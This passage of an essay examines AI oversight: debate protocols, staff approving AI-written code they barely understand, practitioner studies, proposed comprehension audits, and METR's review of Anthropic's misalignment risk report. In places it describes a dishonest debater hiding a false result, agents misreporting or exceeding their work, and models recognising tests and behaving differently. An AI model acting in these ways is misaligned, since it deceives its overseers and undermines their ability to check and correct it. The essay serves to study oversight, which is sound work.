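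Repeatedly splitting a claim in half also fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an adviser predicts a trading book's result for the year by describing what happens each day. A dishonest adviser could choose a believable price for every day and still reach a yearly result that is almost impossible, leaving the opponent no single false step to point to. The original theory also assumed that an honest debater could carry out extraordinarily long calculations. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed forms of debate that allow for chance and require far less computation from the honest side. Their results are mathematical, and people may find such debates hard to judge.

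A debate cannot expose a flaw that neither debater sees. In both the COVID-19 study and Carro and colleagues' study, the two debaters were copies of the same model and presumably had many of the same blind spots. The experimenters made sure one side was defending the truth, and the proof that a tester can tell a real expert from an impostor likewise assumes that one of the two is real. A debate staged by LTCM's lenders between two of its partners in 1997 could have exposed the danger only if one of them had argued that price gaps could widen everywhere at once, which none of the partners seems to have expected.

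Experimenters could get closer to an overseer's real problem by using old strategies whose outcomes are known. They could disguise a pre-crisis trading book that later failed, mix it with books that survived, and have two AI advisers argue over whether to approve each one. The judges would record their decisions before learning which books had failed.

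## Teams approving AI-written work

Unlike the judges in debate experiments, staff at the leading AI companies approve whole programs and experiments that AI agents wrote, and some admit they hardly read the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Google said in 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of its new code and that engineers approved it. OpenAI's president said his company's share was 80 percent, and Anthropic reported more than 80 percent in May. By September Anthropic's share was over 90 percent, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

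Anthropic also estimated that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of this requires the person to understand the work.

Some staff at AI companies say they don't fully read or understand the work that AI does for them. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code and that colleagues are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that people were still reading the code a generation or so of models earlier, but that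 staff now had little choice but to ask a second AI to read the first one's output.

These are a few individuals, quoted by researchers who want the companies to change. Bodkin and colleagues provide broader evidence from code changes proposed to public software projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of lines the typical regular contributor submitted each quarter rose from about 6,000 to almost 18,000. People reviewed most changes in both periods, but their comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. Multiplying the two trends suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code. This is only a rough measure of attention, because the two figures cover different groups of contributors and a reviewer who left no comments may still have read carefully.

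### Approving and understanding

Lumbroso (2026) observes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that a person who understands nothing about an agent's work can still satisfy a rule that only requires them to approve or reject it. He is concerned about approvals whose grounds nobody could find afterwards. He doesn't object to short approvals, since a single word can follow careful thought if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them.

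Suppose an agent reports that it settled a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The report could be true, or it could be a way to avoid further questions. If the agent adds that the older version relied on a component the team had removed, a reviewer can check whether the component is gone. Lumbroso wants agents to explain every important choice by giving a condition under which they would have chosen differently, such as the component still being there. An agent could make up a condition, but a reviewer could then find that it was false.

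Lumbroso also gives an example of useful oversight without full understanding. He had AI agents build a mobile app in a programming language he did not read, and he checked screenshots and whether each task he had specified could be carried out. He acknowledges that only someone else could have verified the agents' technical reasons. The example is also his own account of a single project.

### What practitioners say about their agents

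*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. In the survey, 73.0 percent said they understood their agents' behaviour fully, 24.3 percent partially and 0.9 percent not at all. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent.

The researchers warn against comparing the two results directly. The survey offered fixed answers while the interviews were open-ended, both relied on volunteers, and neither tested what people understood. But an interview makes people describe what they know, and in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments people rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. The same effect may account for some of the gap between the survey and the interviews.

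The survey answers are also hard to reconcile. Of the 115 respondents, 62.6 percent had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. Given how many respondents claimed full understanding, at least 41 must have reported both. They may have meant that they understood agents well enough to know that agents misreport their work, but someone who cannot tell what an agent did has an important gap in understanding.

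Agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file, which gives people a chance to intervene. Fewer than half of the respondents who answered questions about these requests said they read them carefully. A third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything."

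According to a figure cited by Salerno and colleagues, users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93 percent of its permission requests. That alone does not show carelessness, because most requests may be harmless. An experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe is more worrying. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and when the agent did more than it should have, a person had usually approved the action explicitly.

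### Finished analyses that people could not explain

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The participants, who were designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, thought aloud as they worked with an AI agent. The task came from a real hiring test that had allowed several days.

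The data did not record who had left, as participants could read in the instructions. They had to construct a substitute label, and the agent tended to do this badly. Suppose the agent labels everyone who works short hours and attends few meetings as likely to leave, then trains a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. The model will predict the label correctly nearly every time, but only because the agent used the same two measures to define it.

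Of the 15 participants who produced a working model, 11 had a model with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it. When the researchers tried the task in advance, the agent's flawed models had reported accuracy of about 90 percent or more. Such a high score on data with no record of departures was a warning to anyone who knew what scores were normal, much like Leeson's profit at Barings.

Afterwards the researchers asked what kind of model the participant had built, how it defined leaving, which data it used, whether the real outcome was missing, and whether the model was circular. Two designers who were new to data science had submitted complete analyses but scored zero. One of them had messaged the agent only twice, first to ask for a plan to fulfil the pasted instructions and then to ask whether the result met the requirements.

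The eight participants with more data-science expertise averaged 51 percent on these questions, compared with 22 percent for the novices. But three of the eight scored zero. One had handed the work to three agents and run out of time before reviewing it.

Understanding the work took time away from finishing it. The seven people who understood their work best completed 30 percent of the required analysis on average, compared with 76 percent for the other eleven. The work of those seven was somewhat more valid, at 62 percent against 51, but that difference could easily be due to chance. People who had trusted AI more beforehand felt more confident in what they produced, but graders did not rate their work more highly.

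Ma and colleagues present these results as hypotheses because the participants were few, came from one company and worked under a tight time limit. The agent also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. And participants chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated most may have been those who would have understood least anyway.

Randomised experiments avoid that last problem. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports one on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). According to the passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, using AI impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, without making people significantly more efficient on average. This is stronger evidence that AI use itself reduces understanding. But these developers were learning something new, and an engineer who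 has maintained a system for years may lose much less understanding by letting an agent change it.

### How developers and biologists check agents

Developers who use agents at work have found ways to avoid reading everything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced users in July and August 2025. The users set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work.

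The reviewers relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an account of what it had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed outputs and summaries for signs of trouble. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they knew little about, where they were least able to catch mistakes. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language learned within the past month, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". Another gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed. As with Goldman's experts, such agreement is weaker evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

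Some developers were stricter. One read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues made decisions that depended on someone knowing exactly how it worked. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most delegated fairly small tasks. Today's agents take on much longer tasks, which probably makes it harder to read every line.

Biologists had an advantage because they could compare an AI agent's results with images of the tissue. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use Anthropic's Claude Science on data from the biologists' own work. One task was to mark the boundary of each cell in an image. A biologist could then lay the boundaries over the image and see whether they fitted.

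All ten participants inspected images, but eight had trouble following what the agent was doing as it ran. One wanted to stop it "because I don't know what it's doing". This participant later opened the data in a separate image viewer and concluded that the agent had removed the background signal correctly. Knowing what tissue should look like was enough to judge that step without following the agent's code. But getting a suitable image could be slow, and one participant got a working view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. The analysis sessions lasted about an hour, and the records of what participants inspected do not show how many errors they missed.

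### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose examining the people who approve AI-written work, much as a university examines a student on a thesis. Their comprehension audit starts with a contribution, a piece of work with a definite purpose, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it.

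Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team that produces more code while its reviewers comment less. They study the work before telling the team. For the random selections,

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − share of contributions that would fail)ⁿ, where n is the number of audits

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
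|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

A sample like this can serve its main purpose of revealing that understanding has declined across a company, but it could easily miss a single dangerous contribution. If a company makes 400 contributions in a quarter and auditors examine 17 at random, each contribution has about a 4 percent chance of being examined.

The team then attends a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, at short notice. Its members may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions, and they must disclose anything they learned after completing the contribution. At least one of them must be able to answer questions about every important point.

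A team approving AI-written work needs a deep understanding of the design, the software's behavior and the reasons for the main decisions. It also needs to know the findings and the analysis behind them well. It needs only a limited understanding of the AI model's inner workings, because nobody in the industry can fully explain why such models behave as they do.

If the team fails, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team shows that it has fixed the problem. The pause normally continues during an appeal. After repeated failures, the unit can lose its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases.

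Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the examination with a fictional team whose software tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens when a test run stops early, and the leader wrongly says the software excludes it. The software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that never finished could win. Nobody present knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although colleagues had reviewed every change and the automatic tests had passed.

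In a second example, an engineer gets an odd result, repeats the test, and reports the normal second result without finding the cause. The team passes the audit because the engineer knows the cause is unresolved and can discuss it, even though the engineer cannot justify discarding the first result. The audit tests whether people understand their work, so people can pass and still be wrong. LTCM's partners would probably have passed, while Barings' senior managers would probably have failed because they misidentified which futures supposedly made most of Leeson's profit.

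No laboratory currently has to run such an examination. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to understand high-risk systems, but it doesn't require a test of whether they do. US guidance on banks' models excludes AI agents.

### Would the audits be worth it?

The examinations themselves would take fairly little time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time (about seven staff hours per audit), not counting the auditors' training and access to internal systems. Teams would lose more time before the examinations, because they would have to work slowly enough to understand what they approve. Ma and colleagues' participants finished much less work when they did that.

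A failed audit could also delay a release while competitors carry on, so a company that controlled the grading would be tempted to make it easier, just as Credit Suisse raised Archegos's limits after the fund breached them. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer auditors the company does not choose, but few organisations have the expertise, and most depend on the laboratories' voluntary cooperation.

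Teams might rehearse for an audit. Short notice, unexpected follow-up questions and records from the time of the work all make this harder, but the proposal does not specify how short the notice should be. A team given a few days' notice could have an AI system explain the code before the audit. Its members would then understand more than they did when they approved the work, which has some value, but the auditors would overestimate how well the company normally understands its code.

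Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot with no failures could mean either that staff understood their work or that the examination was too easy. Auditors could test the examination by secretly including volunteers who had approved something without reading it.

Some developers think people may not need to understand the code. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees argued that if people guarantee that the tests capture everything the product should do, they can treat the code as a black box and let AI rewrite it whenever the requirements change. Relying on tests would suit the volume of AI-written work far better than having people read it, but someone still has to know what the tests should cover. Two of Ma and colleagues' participants had agents criticise the work or check it against the requirements, and both finished the analysis without discovering that their models were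 circular.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. Their own proposal needs the same kind of evidence, since nobody has yet shown that teams who pass an audit release safer systems. The case for requiring understanding seems strongest where faults appear late and are hard to reverse. A broken button on a website is easy to spot and fix, but a flaw in a model's training code may go unnoticed, and fixing it may require retraining the model.

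AI models can also undermine tests of their own behaviour. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe and behave differently in them. A good result may then be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside evaluators already examine some of the companies' safety claims, but not how well staff understand the code. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot assessment in early 2026 of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so.

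In May, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating AI research. It also issued an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

METR published its next review, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarised METR as questioning the Risk Report's methods while affirming that the risk was low.

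METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. An overseer who can only sign or refuse cannot express this kind of agreement, in which the conclusion is probably right but the argument for it is weak.

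A judgment that depends on what models cannot yet do may soon be out of date. In a later investigation, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down. METR disclosed that the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to take part of METR's judgment on trust, but they know it, unlike the investors who were reassured by the SEC's examinations of Madoff.
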